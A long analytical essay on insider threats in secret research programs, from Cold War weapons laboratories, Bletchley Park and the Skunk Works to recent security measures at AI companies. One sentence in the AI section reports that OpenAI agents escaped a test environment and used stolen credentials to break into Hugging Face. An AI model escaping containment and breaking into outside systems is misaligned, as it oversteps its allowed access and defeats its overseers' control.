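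Energy Department officials expected only about 2 percent of the people tested to fail. The panel replied that examiners could reach such a low figure only by passing people with suspicious results, some of whom might be spies. It also cited a Defense Department experiment in which screening tests were right 56 to 83 percent of the time, excluding inconclusive results, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

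The Sandia panel did support some strict security measures. It wanted more rigorous background investigations and more compartments, so that one insider could not steal most of a laboratory's secrets.

The same arithmetic applies to other warning signs. In a separate inquiry, the CIA reviewed 90 people from one office and was left with ten suspects, because so many had personal problems that nobody stood out. Ames drank heavily, but the CIA Inspector General concluded that drinking could not identify spies, because drinking is common and spying is very rare.

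### Deterrence and confessions

Supporters of polygraphs reasonably reply that a test can be useful even if it cannot reliably identify liars, because people who fear it may behave better or confess. The National Academy committee accepted that screening could deter violations and increase admissions. The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, claims accuracy of 80 to 98 percent across 80 research projects, but most of those projects concerned specific incidents.

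Ames's case offers some evidence that polygraphs deter spying. The CIA had not tested him for about nine years when he approached the KGB, and he later said that he might not have done it if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. A convicted spy's account of his own motives is weak evidence, and he kept spying after his next two tests. Still, fear of a test plausibly matters most before someone commits a crime, because a spy who has passed one has less to fear from the next.

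Edward Lee Howard's case supports the claim about confessions. The CIA hired Howard in 1981 and briefed him on its operations in Moscow. During a polygraph in 1983, he made admissions that raised serious doubts about his suitability, and the agency abruptly fired him. Howard grew bitter and is believed to have met the KGB in January 1985. He apparently revealed several operations, and he fled the country that September.

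The polygraph identified an unsuitable employee, but only after he had learned the secrets. An earlier test or a less abrupt dismissal might have prevented the damage.

### The case for stricter security

The best argument for tightening security at the weapons laboratories in 1999 was that they had never properly enforced the ordinary rules. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, chaired by former senator Warren Rudman, reviewed more than 700 documents and interviewed more than 100 witnesses. It concluded that the Energy Department had the worst record on secrecy its members had ever seen.

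The board had ample evidence for this. Los Alamos had once left designs of advanced nuclear weapons on library shelves open to the public. One laboratory gave Q clearances to more than 2,000 employees who did not need classified information, and elsewhere people got access to secure areas just to shorten the walk from their cars. At one site an employee confessed to installing an illegal wiretap, but the government did not prosecute.

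Officials had also ignored specific warnings. In 1986 department inspectors reported that a user at one laboratory could move secret files to the open part of a computer system without being detected. Prosecutors later accused Wen Ho Lee of moving files in much this way. Inspectors found the same kind of weakness at Los Alamos in 1994, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Redmond Panel* (2000), and nobody fixed it.

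Rudman's board also rejected the idea that good science requires loose security. It cited NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, both of which had respectable security records and did excellent technical work. It argued that leaders should act on the probability of danger without waiting for proof. This argument is strong for nuclear weapons, because a laboratory with poor controls may never find out what it has lost.

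The comparison with NASA and DARPA is weaker than it looks, because NASA does mostly open work and DARPA mainly pays outside researchers and runs no large weapons laboratory. The board acknowledged that there was hard evidence of only sporadic penetrations by foreign intelligence services, and that the actual damage might be unknowable. Most of the failures it listed called for better computer controls, fewer unnecessary clearances and clearer responsibility rather than polygraphs.

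Paul Redmond, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, led the second review. His team did support polygraphs, calling them an essential part of efforts to detect and deter spies. The team accepted that polygraphs were not scientifically precise and expected a significant number of false positives, but thought they were useful alongside other methods.

Redmond's most persuasive finding was that the laboratories did not combine the information they had about their staff. In many espionage cases, investigators learned only after catching a spy that different people had noticed different warning signs. Yet the department's field offices would not share personnel files with its counterintelligence staff, or even tell them when someone lost a clearance. At Livermore and Sandia, counterintelligence officers had no access to some special access programs, so there may have been nobody watching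 for spies in the most sensitive work. The Ames case suggests that fixing these gaps would have helped more than many additional polygraphs.

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence report also offered the NSA as a model. The NSA's mathematicians resembled the laboratories' scientists but accepted polygraphs because they had faced them from the start of their careers. This is good evidence that talented researchers can work under strict rules, but weaker evidence that existing staff would accept new rules.

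Thirteen years later, Snowden took secrets from the same agency. Redmond's team had warned that several thousand system administrators at the weapons laboratories had very wide access. The team wrote less about this problem than about polygraphs, though it called computer security the laboratories' biggest challenge.

Rudman's board also found that the investigation that led to Lee was too narrow. By 1995 the United States had a Chinese document describing seven American warheads. Investigators looked into only one of them, the W88, and considered only bomb designers at the national laboratories as suspects, even though people across the Defense Department and its contractors had held key information about that warhead since at least 1983. Investigators who start with too few suspects may pursue the wrong person while the real source keeps working.

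### James Angleton's mole hunt

James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, did great damage by looking for a spy who may not have existed. In 1961 a KGB defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, told the CIA that it had a Soviet agent in its ranks and gave a few clues, including that the agent's name began with K. Angleton trusted him, and over the following years investigators considered dozens of officers as suspects.

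The CIA's mole hunters never found a Soviet agent among the officers they suspected, but several innocent officers lost promotions or had to leave. Peter Karlow, who came under suspicion partly because his name began with K, resigned in 1963. Congress later passed a law that let the CIA compensate him and some others. The hunt also damaged the agency's main work, because an officer who suspects that every Soviet volunteer is a KGB plant will recruit very few. The CIA imprisoned the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko for more than three years because officials thought he was a KGB plant, and later decided that he was genuine.

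Angleton had reason to worry, because his friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, had been a Soviet agent for decades. But Angleton was wrong to keep treating weak evidence as strong after years of investigation had failed to support it.

The hunt may even have helped Ames, by accusing so many innocent people that the CIA became reluctant to search for spies among its own staff. The CIA Inspector General found that counterintelligence at the agency had never recovered its legitimacy after Angleton's excesses, and that people used his memory to play down the need for it. By 1986 the CIA's director was complaining that his operations staff would not accept even the possibility that a colleague was a Soviet spy.

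The FBI made a similar mistake in the 1990s, when it suspected CIA officer Brian Kelley of spying that its own agent Robert Hanssen had done. Kelley passed a polygraph, but investigators were already convinced of his guilt and did not take the result as evidence of innocence. He spent well over a year on leave before the FBI arrested Hanssen in 2001. The FBI had never given Hanssen a polygraph.

### Preventing insider acts

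Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, drew lessons from past insider cases in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They advise organizations not to assume that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere, that background checks will solve them, or that colleagues will act on warning signs. The CIA made all three assumptions with Ames.

One example is Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher who had worked with secret biological material for years. The FBI concluded that Ivins had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He had described paranoid and delusional thoughts in emails to a colleague the year before, but nobody removed his access. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the laboratory's problem was that it failed to act on what people already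 knew.

Bunn and Sagan also warn that insiders learn how security works and plan around it. In 1992 an employee at Luch, a Russian nuclear institute, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts. He knew how much material the plant normally wrote off as losses and stayed within that limit. More background checks would probably have done little to stop him, but more precise measurements might have caught him.

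Their advice is therefore to use several kinds of protection and to plan for some of them to fail. The cases were chosen because security failed, so they cannot show which protections work best. The advice is still sound, because a measure that catches careless thieves may not stop a patient one.

Bunn and Sagan also warn against ignoring disgruntled staff, and there is some broader evidence for this. In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University studied 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged computer systems, and found that most had acted after something went wrong at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. Most unhappy employees never sabotage anything, so employers cannot use this finding to identify who will. But it suggests that they can lower the risk by handling disputes and departures well.

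Andrew Moore and colleagues, also at Carnegie Mellon, surveyed organizations with insider threat programs for *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016). They found fewer reported incidents where staff felt that their employer valued and supported them. They recommend adding fair treatment, help with personal problems and good management to the usual restrictions and monitoring.

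The survey was small and exploratory, and causation could run the other way, since an organization may start treating its staff with suspicion after an insider incident. But the finding fits the experiment in which people under surveillance cheated more, an effect that was weaker among those who thought their employer was fair. Treating staff well also has other benefits, so an employer loses little if the effect on security turns out to be small.

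Good treatment would probably not have stopped Fuchs or Montes, who spied because of their political beliefs, but it might have made a difference to Howard. Good treatment also does not mean overlooking misconduct. For years, Ames's managers tolerated his drinking, unreported meetings with Soviet officials and careless handling of secrets, and kept giving him sensitive jobs. The CIA Inspector General thought that if they had dealt with these problems as they arose, Ames might never have been in a position to betray so many people.

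## How have secret programs kept good researchers?

Decent treatment alone will not keep researchers who can easily find other jobs. They also want interesting work and good colleagues, and heavy security can deprive them of both. Some high-security programs have still attracted excellent people, mostly by letting them talk and experiment freely inside the guarded boundary. War, coercion or a lack of other employers helped nearly all of these programs, so their management deserves only part of the credit.

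### Secret journals and conferences

After the Second World War, scientists at the US national laboratories could not openly publish much of their work on reactors and weapons. The historian Peter Westwick writes in *Secret Science* (2000) that they and their managers built a classified community with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. He thinks the scientists accepted secrecy out of pragmatism and patriotism.

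One of these publications was *Nuclear Science and Technology* (1955), a secret journal about reactors with editors from Oak Ridge, Argonne, Hanford and several companies. It had a circulation of over 1,000, and its editors estimated that more than 5,000 people read it. They wanted papers that ordinary journals would have printed if the work had not been secret. They also invited readers to criticize articles, point out conflicting data and send in half-finished ideas for new reactors, though fewer ideas arrived than they had hoped.

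An article in the December 1955 issue shows how colleagues could check one another's work. R. W. Lamphere of Oak Ridge remeasured how readily neutrons split uranium-238 because he thought another laboratory should test the earlier results. For the fastest neutrons he compared, he got 0.65 barns (a barn is a unit for the target size a nucleus presents), while two Los Alamos reports had given 0.51 and 0.56. Later measurements were about 0.55, so Lamphere's figure was probably less accurate. Still, a reader designing a reactor could see that the laboratories disagreed.

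The journal's editors rejected papers on weapons development and anything that would reveal how much nuclear material the country was producing. When the government declassified a large amount of reactor research in 1955, the editors asked readers whether a secret journal was still worth having. The journal seems to have been a substitute that scientists would happily give up for open publication.

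Scientists also had some influence over what stayed secret. John Manley, Oppenheimer's wartime assistant, wrote in *Secret science* (1950) that scientists had judged the conflicts between security and openness in the atomic energy program. A physicist is probably more willing to be told not to publish by another physicist than by a security officer.

This community gave up outside recognition. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, reproduces an account in which many Los Alamos and Sandia scientists said they felt cut off from mainstream research. Some academics refused to send them early copies of papers because the lab scientists could send nothing back. Most of the lab scientists regretted that their secret work did nothing to advance their fields.

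Canada's nuclear program shows that some researchers would not accept the restrictions of secret work. *Security and the shaping of identity for nuclear specialists* (Johnston, 2011) describes how the Chalk River laboratory failed to recruit the reactor expert Walter Zinn as its leader. The laboratory's director complained that security was hurting recruitment and that a few of his staff would probably leave if they could not publish.

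Los Alamos still has a secret journal, Weapons Review Letters, but now releases some of its papers. *An academic approach* (Spivey, 2026) reports that the journal published 46 papers on the science of the Manhattan Project and 35 on early fusion research. Open journals then published 23 of the Manhattan Project papers and 14 of the fusion papers. These papers were mostly about history, so the share of current weapons research that scientists can publish openly is probably much lower.

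### The Skunk Works

Lockheed's Skunk Works, a small group that designs secret aircraft, is the best-known example of fast work done in secret. In 1943 Kelly Johnson's team designed and built the XP-80 jet fighter in 143 days, a week less than the contract allowed, according to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works Legacy*. The factory had no room for them, so they worked in a rented circus tent. The team's U-2 spy plane first flew in 1955, about eight months after the government approved it.

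Johnson later wrote down his methods, which the company has published as *Kelly's 14 Rules*. He wrote that the manager should have almost complete control and report to a division president or higher, and that the number of people connected with a project should be restricted "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10 and 25 percent of the usual staff.

Keeping teams small made compartments less necessary. A normal project with 200 people has 19,900 possible pairs of colleagues, while one with 50 has 1,225. Members of a team of 50 can know most of what their colleagues are doing without many meetings, and fewer people could leak it.

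Only one of the 14 rules is directly about security, and it requires strict control over outsiders' access. Most of the others cut paperwork, speed up decisions or require trust between the company and its military customer. Another lets good engineers earn more without supervising more people. The group's speed therefore came mostly from authority and simplicity. Secrecy probably helped by keeping away officials who would have asked for changes.

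The Skunk Works gave up much of the checking that large programs get. Johnson wanted less duplicate inspection and insisted that the company test its own aircraft in flight. That works if the team is very good and honest with its customer. The Navy's A-12 bomber program also kept outsiders away, but its contractors played down a huge cost overrun.

Secrecy caused other problems. Ben Rich, who succeeded Johnson, estimated in his memoir that classification could add up to 25 percent to a manufacturer's costs. In the late 1980s, some workers on Lockheed's stealth projects fell ill and complained that secrecy rules kept them from telling their doctors which chemicals they had handled.

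Johnson thought his methods were common sense, but competitors found them hard to copy, according to *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works*. A company can easily restrict visitors, but its senior managers may be much less willing to leave a project alone.

### Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, was much larger and more divided. It grew from about 200 people in September 1939 to 8,743 at the end of 1944 (Grey and Sturdy, 2006, *Historicising Knowledge-Intensive Organizations*). Perhaps 1,000 of them did high-level work such as codebreaking, translation and intelligence analysis. Many of the others never learned that Bletchley was reading Germany's Enigma messages.

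Bletchley's managers recruited the first codebreakers through friends at universities, and had picked out about 60 suitable people before the war. A professor who recommended a former student could vouch for the student's ability and character. Bletchley generally found enough codebreakers this way, and had more trouble finding mechanics, radio operators and clerical supervisors.

In the sections that broke Enigma messages and analyzed them, ability counted for more than rank, and a major might work for a lieutenant or a younger civilian. According to a postwar internal review of Hut 3, which analyzed German army and air force messages, managers let people who did good work do it in their own way and rarely responded to mistakes with reprimands or a search for culprits. The reviewers were praising their own section, but their account is the opposite of what staff at Los Alamos described in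 2000.

The organization around Bletchley's sections was a mess. Bletchley had 47 fairly independent sections and no organization chart, according to *From Bletchley Park to NICE*, Lamont's (2012) review of Christopher Grey's *Decoding Organization*. Grey's book quotes a 1943 memo in which Nigel de Grey, the deputy head, joked that anyone proposing such a structure would be sent to an asylum.

Friendships made up for some of this. Lamont gives the example of the heads of the naval and army sections, who both needed the scarce machines that tested Enigma settings. They had been friends at university and settled the matter between themselves. Informal ties like these can carry knowledge between compartments, but only between people who already know each other, which left out clerks from different backgrounds.

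The barriers still did damage. SIGINT Historian's blog post *Need to Know and Action-On* (2022) explains that secrecy led people to value decrypted messages above other intelligence. The section studying Germany's experimental weapons therefore could not get enough coverage of the radio networks that revealed the V-1 and V-2, since that information came from uncoded messages and operators' chat. The post also says that strict need-to-know rules probably helped delay replacing Allied convoy codes after decrypts showed that Germany was reading them, though historians have not studied this closely.

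By the end of the war, Bletchley had relaxed the rules where they did the most harm. The section that assigned work to British radio stations in the European theater now told everyone involved what they needed to collect and why. If checking a reserve unit once a week was enough, the section could then stop monitoring it all day and use the receivers elsewhere.

Bletchley's trust in university contacts also left it open to spies. John Cairncross, a Cambridge graduate who worked there in 1942 and 1943, gave decrypted German messages to the Soviet Union. Sealed sections limited what he could learn, but the people who recruited and worked with him did not realize he was spying.

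*The Hidden History of Bletchley Park* argues that Bletchley became a regimented and fairly typical wartime institution. That is probably true of most of its staff. In the office that ran the British cipher machines, for example, managers recorded output per machine and per worker. The freedom people associate with Bletchley mostly belonged to a small elite.

### Arzamas-16

The Soviet Union built its first nuclear weapons laboratory in 1946 at Sarov, a town about 400 kilometers east of Moscow. Officials removed the town from maps and later called it Arzamas-16. Prisoners did much of the construction. Scientists lived behind guarded fences, needed permission to leave, and in the early years often could not leave even for holidays.

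In return, they got better food and housing than most people in the war-ruined country, and some protection from political campaigns. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how the physicist Lev Altshuler told a visiting commission that he disagreed with the official line on genetics, when it was dangerous to do so. Officials wanted to remove him. Yuli Khariton, the laboratory's scientific director, called Lavrenty Beria, the police chief who ran the bomb project. Beria asked whether Khariton really needed Altshuler, and let him stay when Khariton said yes.

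Although the laboratory's first bomb closely copied a stolen American design, its scientists went on to develop hydrogen bombs largely from their own ideas.

The scientists had given up their freedom of movement, and for decades the public did not know most of their names. They were also protected only as long as they kept their opinions within the laboratory. Andrei Sakharov, its most famous physicist, lost his access to secret work in 1968 after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad.

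Events after the Soviet collapse suggest how much the supplies had mattered. The closed cities kept their fences and their skilled staff, but the government often paid wages months late. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of Russia's second weapons laboratory, killed himself after failing to find money to pay his employees. When Valentin Tikhonov surveyed nuclear specialists in the closed cities for the Carnegie Endowment a few years later, most were earning less than $50 a month. Many had taken second jobs, but most still did not want to work abroad. That may reflect loyalty, family ties or a lack of good offers.

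### Unclassified research at the weapons laboratories

US weapons laboratories can offer researchers time for open science. Under the Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) program, a laboratory spends part of its budget on projects that its own researchers propose. The law sets this part at 5 to 7 percent of the money the Energy Department gives each weapons laboratory for national security work.

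Much of this research is unclassified, which helps with the long wait for clearances. A new postdoctoral researcher can start on an LDRD project without a clearance, publish the results and get to know the staff. Managers can judge the researcher's work before offering a permanent job. Someone who then moves to weapons work can still do some open research, which partly addresses the complaint about being cut off.

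In recent annual reports, Los Alamos and Livermore each say that Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) supported roughly half or more of their postdoctoral researchers, many of whom later join the permanent staff. The laboratories use such figures to defend the program's budget, and they may count a researcher as supported even if LDRD pays only part of the salary. Some of these researchers would surely have come anyway. Still, the figures show that the program is a major route into the laboratories, though the 2025 ban on citizens of four countries has narrowed it.

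LDRD did not prevent the trouble at Los Alamos in 1999 and 2000. Congress made it worse by cutting the limit on LDRD spending from 6 percent to 4 percent for fiscal year 2000, just as security was tightening. Congress restored the 6 percent limit the following year. Some of the recruiting problems blamed on security may therefore have come from less money for open research.

### Which common features helped?

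Open discussion inside a guarded boundary is the best-supported practice, because some organizations improved when they allowed more of it. Bletchley made better use of its radio receivers, and the soldiers running calculations at Los Alamos worked faster after Feynman told them what the numbers were for. The weekly colloquium at Los Alamos followed the same principle, as did the Hamre Commission's later plan to guard a few "islands" of secrets.

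At Livermore, free discussion inside the fence could not replace experience. The young physicists had great freedom within the laboratory, but their first two nuclear tests, in 1953, fizzled, and their first hydrogen bomb test, Koon, failed the next year. Free discussion may have helped them learn from these failures, and the laboratory recovered and was soon designing a successful warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile.

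Small teams can also fail. The Skunk Works used its usual methods to develop the D-21, an unmanned spy plane. In 1966 a D-21 hit the aircraft launching it, and a crew member died. The United States later sent four over China and recovered no usable photographs. A small team can make decisions quickly, but that doesn't make an overambitious idea work. Some projects are also too big for a small team, and 50 people could not have built the factories at Oak Ridge.

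Good pay and housing can attract talented people, who still need time and equipment to do their work. Engineers on the Soviet N1 moon rocket had high status and special privileges in one of the country's most favored secret programs, but all four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. The program was short of money, its leading designers had quarreled, and engineers never tested the complete first stage on the ground.

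The radio stations that intercepted messages for Bletchley had the same purpose as the codebreakers, but workers at one station, Sandridge, could not see how their work served it. In letters to their union's journal, probably in late 1943, they complained that nobody told them enough to make the work interesting. One suggested showing staff a few decoded messages or sending some colleagues to visit Bletchley. In January 1944, Sandridge had a 35 percent success rate at intercepting messages, compared with 49 to 64 percent at the four other stations that Grey and Sturdy list. The stations monitored different signals, so this doesn't prove that low morale reduced Sandridge's rate. Still, telling operators a little more would have had few drawbacks, and Bletchley did tell the women running its codebreaking machines something about why their dull work mattered.

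Johnson and Khariton each had enough authority to weigh security rules against the needs of the work. Because Khariton was also responsible for delivering the bomb, he could defend a scientist whom officials thought unreliable. But giving one leader both responsibilities does not guarantee good judgment. The director of Los Alamos had both in 2004 and still chose a costly stand-down of almost the whole laboratory. Bletchley succeeded even though hardly anyone could describe its chain of command.

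### War, coercion and few other employers

Many of these researchers had little choice about staying. Britain conscripted workers during the war, and Bletchley's head could exempt a fit man from military service by declaring him essential. Sakharov twice declined invitations to join nuclear work, but in 1948 the Soviet government assigned him to a hydrogen bomb group without asking him.

American nuclear specialists had more freedom, but the government was the only customer for much of their work. Johnston describes agreements among the national laboratories not to recruit one another's senior staff. Workers at the Hanford plutonium plant needed permission from their employer, General Electric, before they could apply to DuPont for jobs at the new Savannah River plant. These arrangements kept people in place without making the work more attractive.

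The laboratories also appealed to researchers. Johnston quotes Alvin Weinberg, later the director of Oak Ridge, recalling that the early reactor designers were "like children in a toy factory". They had plenty of money, a new field to explore, and equipment that universities could not match. It would be harder to offset the restrictions of a secret program in a mature field with well-equipped competitors.

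Los Alamos faced this problem as soon as the war ended. It lost more than half its staff within about a year, although its scientists had been free to discuss their work and had just achieved what they came to do. Many wanted to return to universities, and the fear of a German bomb that had brought them to Los Alamos was gone. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer as director, rebuilt the laboratory by improving the housing, supporting basic research and letting scientists publish what they could.

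The Skunk Works is the strongest evidence that good management can keep people without a war or coercion. Southern California had many other aircraft companies during the Cold War, so Kelly Johnson's engineers could have left. Many stayed for years, probably because few other employers would let a small team design a completely new aircraft and see it fly within a year or two.

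## What are AI companies doing about insiders, and what would stricter protection require?

AI researchers can change employers more easily than most weapons designers could, which gives their companies a reason to keep security rules light. Even so, the largest companies have become much stricter since 2025. They have restricted access to projects and rooms, hired former intelligence officers to watch for insiders, and in one disputed case dismissed safety researchers over how they handled information. These steps probably make theft harder for a careless or opportunistic employee. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a study for RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, found that keeping research ideas from a determined foreign intelligence service would take far more, including government-style vetting and control over where staff travel and possibly where they live.

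### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. People using the room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had been an OpenAI engineer since July 2025.

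Prosecutors say security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he was not authorized to use it. They say he entered it on October 5 and appeared to look behind the television. That day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). He had also allegedly used a productivity tool to look up OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.

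Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, not with espionage or stealing trade secrets. The charge is narrower than some officials' statements suggested. The FBI director spoke of an attempt to capture secrets about "super intelligence technology", and the director of national intelligence spoke of foreign threats. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Judge Alex Tse said in November, as quoted in AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

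Prosecutors have still pointed to links with Saudi Arabia. They say a member of the royal family was in regular contact with Alfozan and tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. They also say a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Alfozan's lawyer replied that the official was a relative by marriage and that the wife had left because of her visa, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal. A job offer and a helpful relative could be innocent explanations for these contacts, but they would not explain the two recorders.

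Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). The company says it has seen no evidence of stolen code or customer data. On November 24, Tse ruled that Alfozan could leave jail on a $1 million bond. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume their investigation was over (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

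*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers said the case showed AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls might have made it harder to find out where executives meet, but restricting access to files would not have stopped a recorder from capturing speech. Locked rooms and regular searches for devices would help more, and both are easier on staff than investigating everyone's relatives.

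### Earlier thefts

The best-documented theft from an AI company is Linwei Ding's. Starting in May 2022, Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. He avoided detection partly by pasting the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop and turning the notes into PDFs. Google did not notice until December 2023, by which time he was setting up his own AI company in China. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

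Google already had ordinary monitoring, and Ding got around it with simple tricks. A background check when he joined in 2019 would have found little, because the copying began three years later. Limits on copying text out of sensitive files, or a system that compared badge scans with travel records, might have stopped him.

Thieves can also take secrets to a rival in the same country. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. Questions about foreign contacts would not identify an engineer in that position, because he needs no foreign handler.

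### Limits on access at OpenAI

OpenAI began restricting its staff well before the recorder appeared. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had adopted "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project may discuss it, even in shared office space. OpenAI had also moved some technology onto isolated computers, put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms and blocked unapproved internet connections. One person close to the company told the newspaper that staff at first got access to everything or nothing, and that access later became more selective.

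The newspaper linked the changes partly to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that OpenAI suspected of training its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Tents do nothing to prevent that kind of copying, because anyone who can use a public AI product can collect its answers.

The restrictions also left large gaps. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a November Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, cites five people who said that staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board, beginning before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

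Their main example was a single shared repository that held most of OpenAI's code. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and tangled structure may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain its model weights.

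The five sources were anonymous, and people who lost an argument about security may remember the warnings as clearer than they were. But the claim about the shared repository is specific, and OpenAI disputed the repository's importance, not its existence. Many software companies have such repositories because they let engineers reuse a colleague's work, or fix a bug that affects several projects, without asking permission.

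In August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, one of the sources said. Production engineers keep the company's products running, so the move could delay other work considerably even if researchers noticed no new rules. The main reason may have been concern about AI agents rather than human insiders. A month earlier, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

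### The dismissal of three safety researchers

That incident is also behind a dispute over whether OpenAI was enforcing security or punishing dissent. The company brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over an alleged leak to an outside safety organization.

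OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, as Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not say what information they had shared.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' open letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

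Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose work involves talking to outside investigators can easily break a rule that colleagues have no occasion to break. A written list of what staff could tell METR, and who could approve exceptions, would have made the dispute easier to settle. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it had such a list.

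The effect of the firings on the remaining staff depends more on what they believe happened than on who is right. The letter said the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The people making this claim have a grievance and no longer work with those colleagues. But the experience of Los Alamos would lead one to expect such fear, because staff there stopped reporting lapses once they thought officials would punish them for it.

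### Former intelligence officers

Several companies have hired people who used to catch spies for the government. In August 2025 OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, as Constantin reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), citing the Financial Times. These examples do not show how many such people the companies employ.

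The companies have also divided up their buildings. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separates private meeting rooms from those visitors can use. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. A closed building keeps out thousands of colleagues who have no reason to be there while letting the people inside talk freely, which is close to the arrangement that worked at wartime Los Alamos.

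Anthropic told investors that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more of them. It also warned that foreign states or competitors could pressure employees after they join. Careful identity checks should catch many of the false applicants with little burden on honest ones. Pressure on existing staff is harder to deal with, because a hiring check can't detect a threat that someone receives two years later. An employee who is threatened needs to be able to tell the security team without fear of losing their job.

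Government standards may soon add to these measures. Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, under a voluntary White House accord with six companies. It is not yet clear whether the standards will cover staff vetting or monitoring.

### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

A thief would most want an AI company's model weights and its algorithmic insights, the know-how behind the models. RAND has written a separate security framework for each. Its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out five levels of protection for weights, and the 2026 study extends those levels to algorithmic insights.

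Weights are easier to guard because they are large files that few people need to copy. At the second level for weights, a company already keeps them only on servers, not on laptops. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending it over a connection of 10 megabits per second would take more than 18 days. A company can look for transfers that large or cap the speed at which data leaves its servers.

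A new training technique might fit on one page, and it may exist in code, a chat message, a whiteboard drawing and the memories of 30 people. Even if a company deletes every unauthorized copy, a former employee can still remember how the technique works. Experts at RAND's workshop said that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

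Someone who steals weights can run the model at once but has only that model, while a stolen insight can be applied to many future models if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to build them. A small criminal group would therefore get more from weights, and a rival company or a well-funded state might prefer the insight.

Insights can be very valuable. According to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, so a developer who obtained a full year of such improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power. A thief would gain less than this, because much of that progress came from published research.

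Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them taken from earlier work on model weights. The six they added include drawing secrets out of someone in casual conversation, learning them from former employees, and planting a recorder inside a building. They published the list in July 2026, about two months before OpenAI found a recorder.

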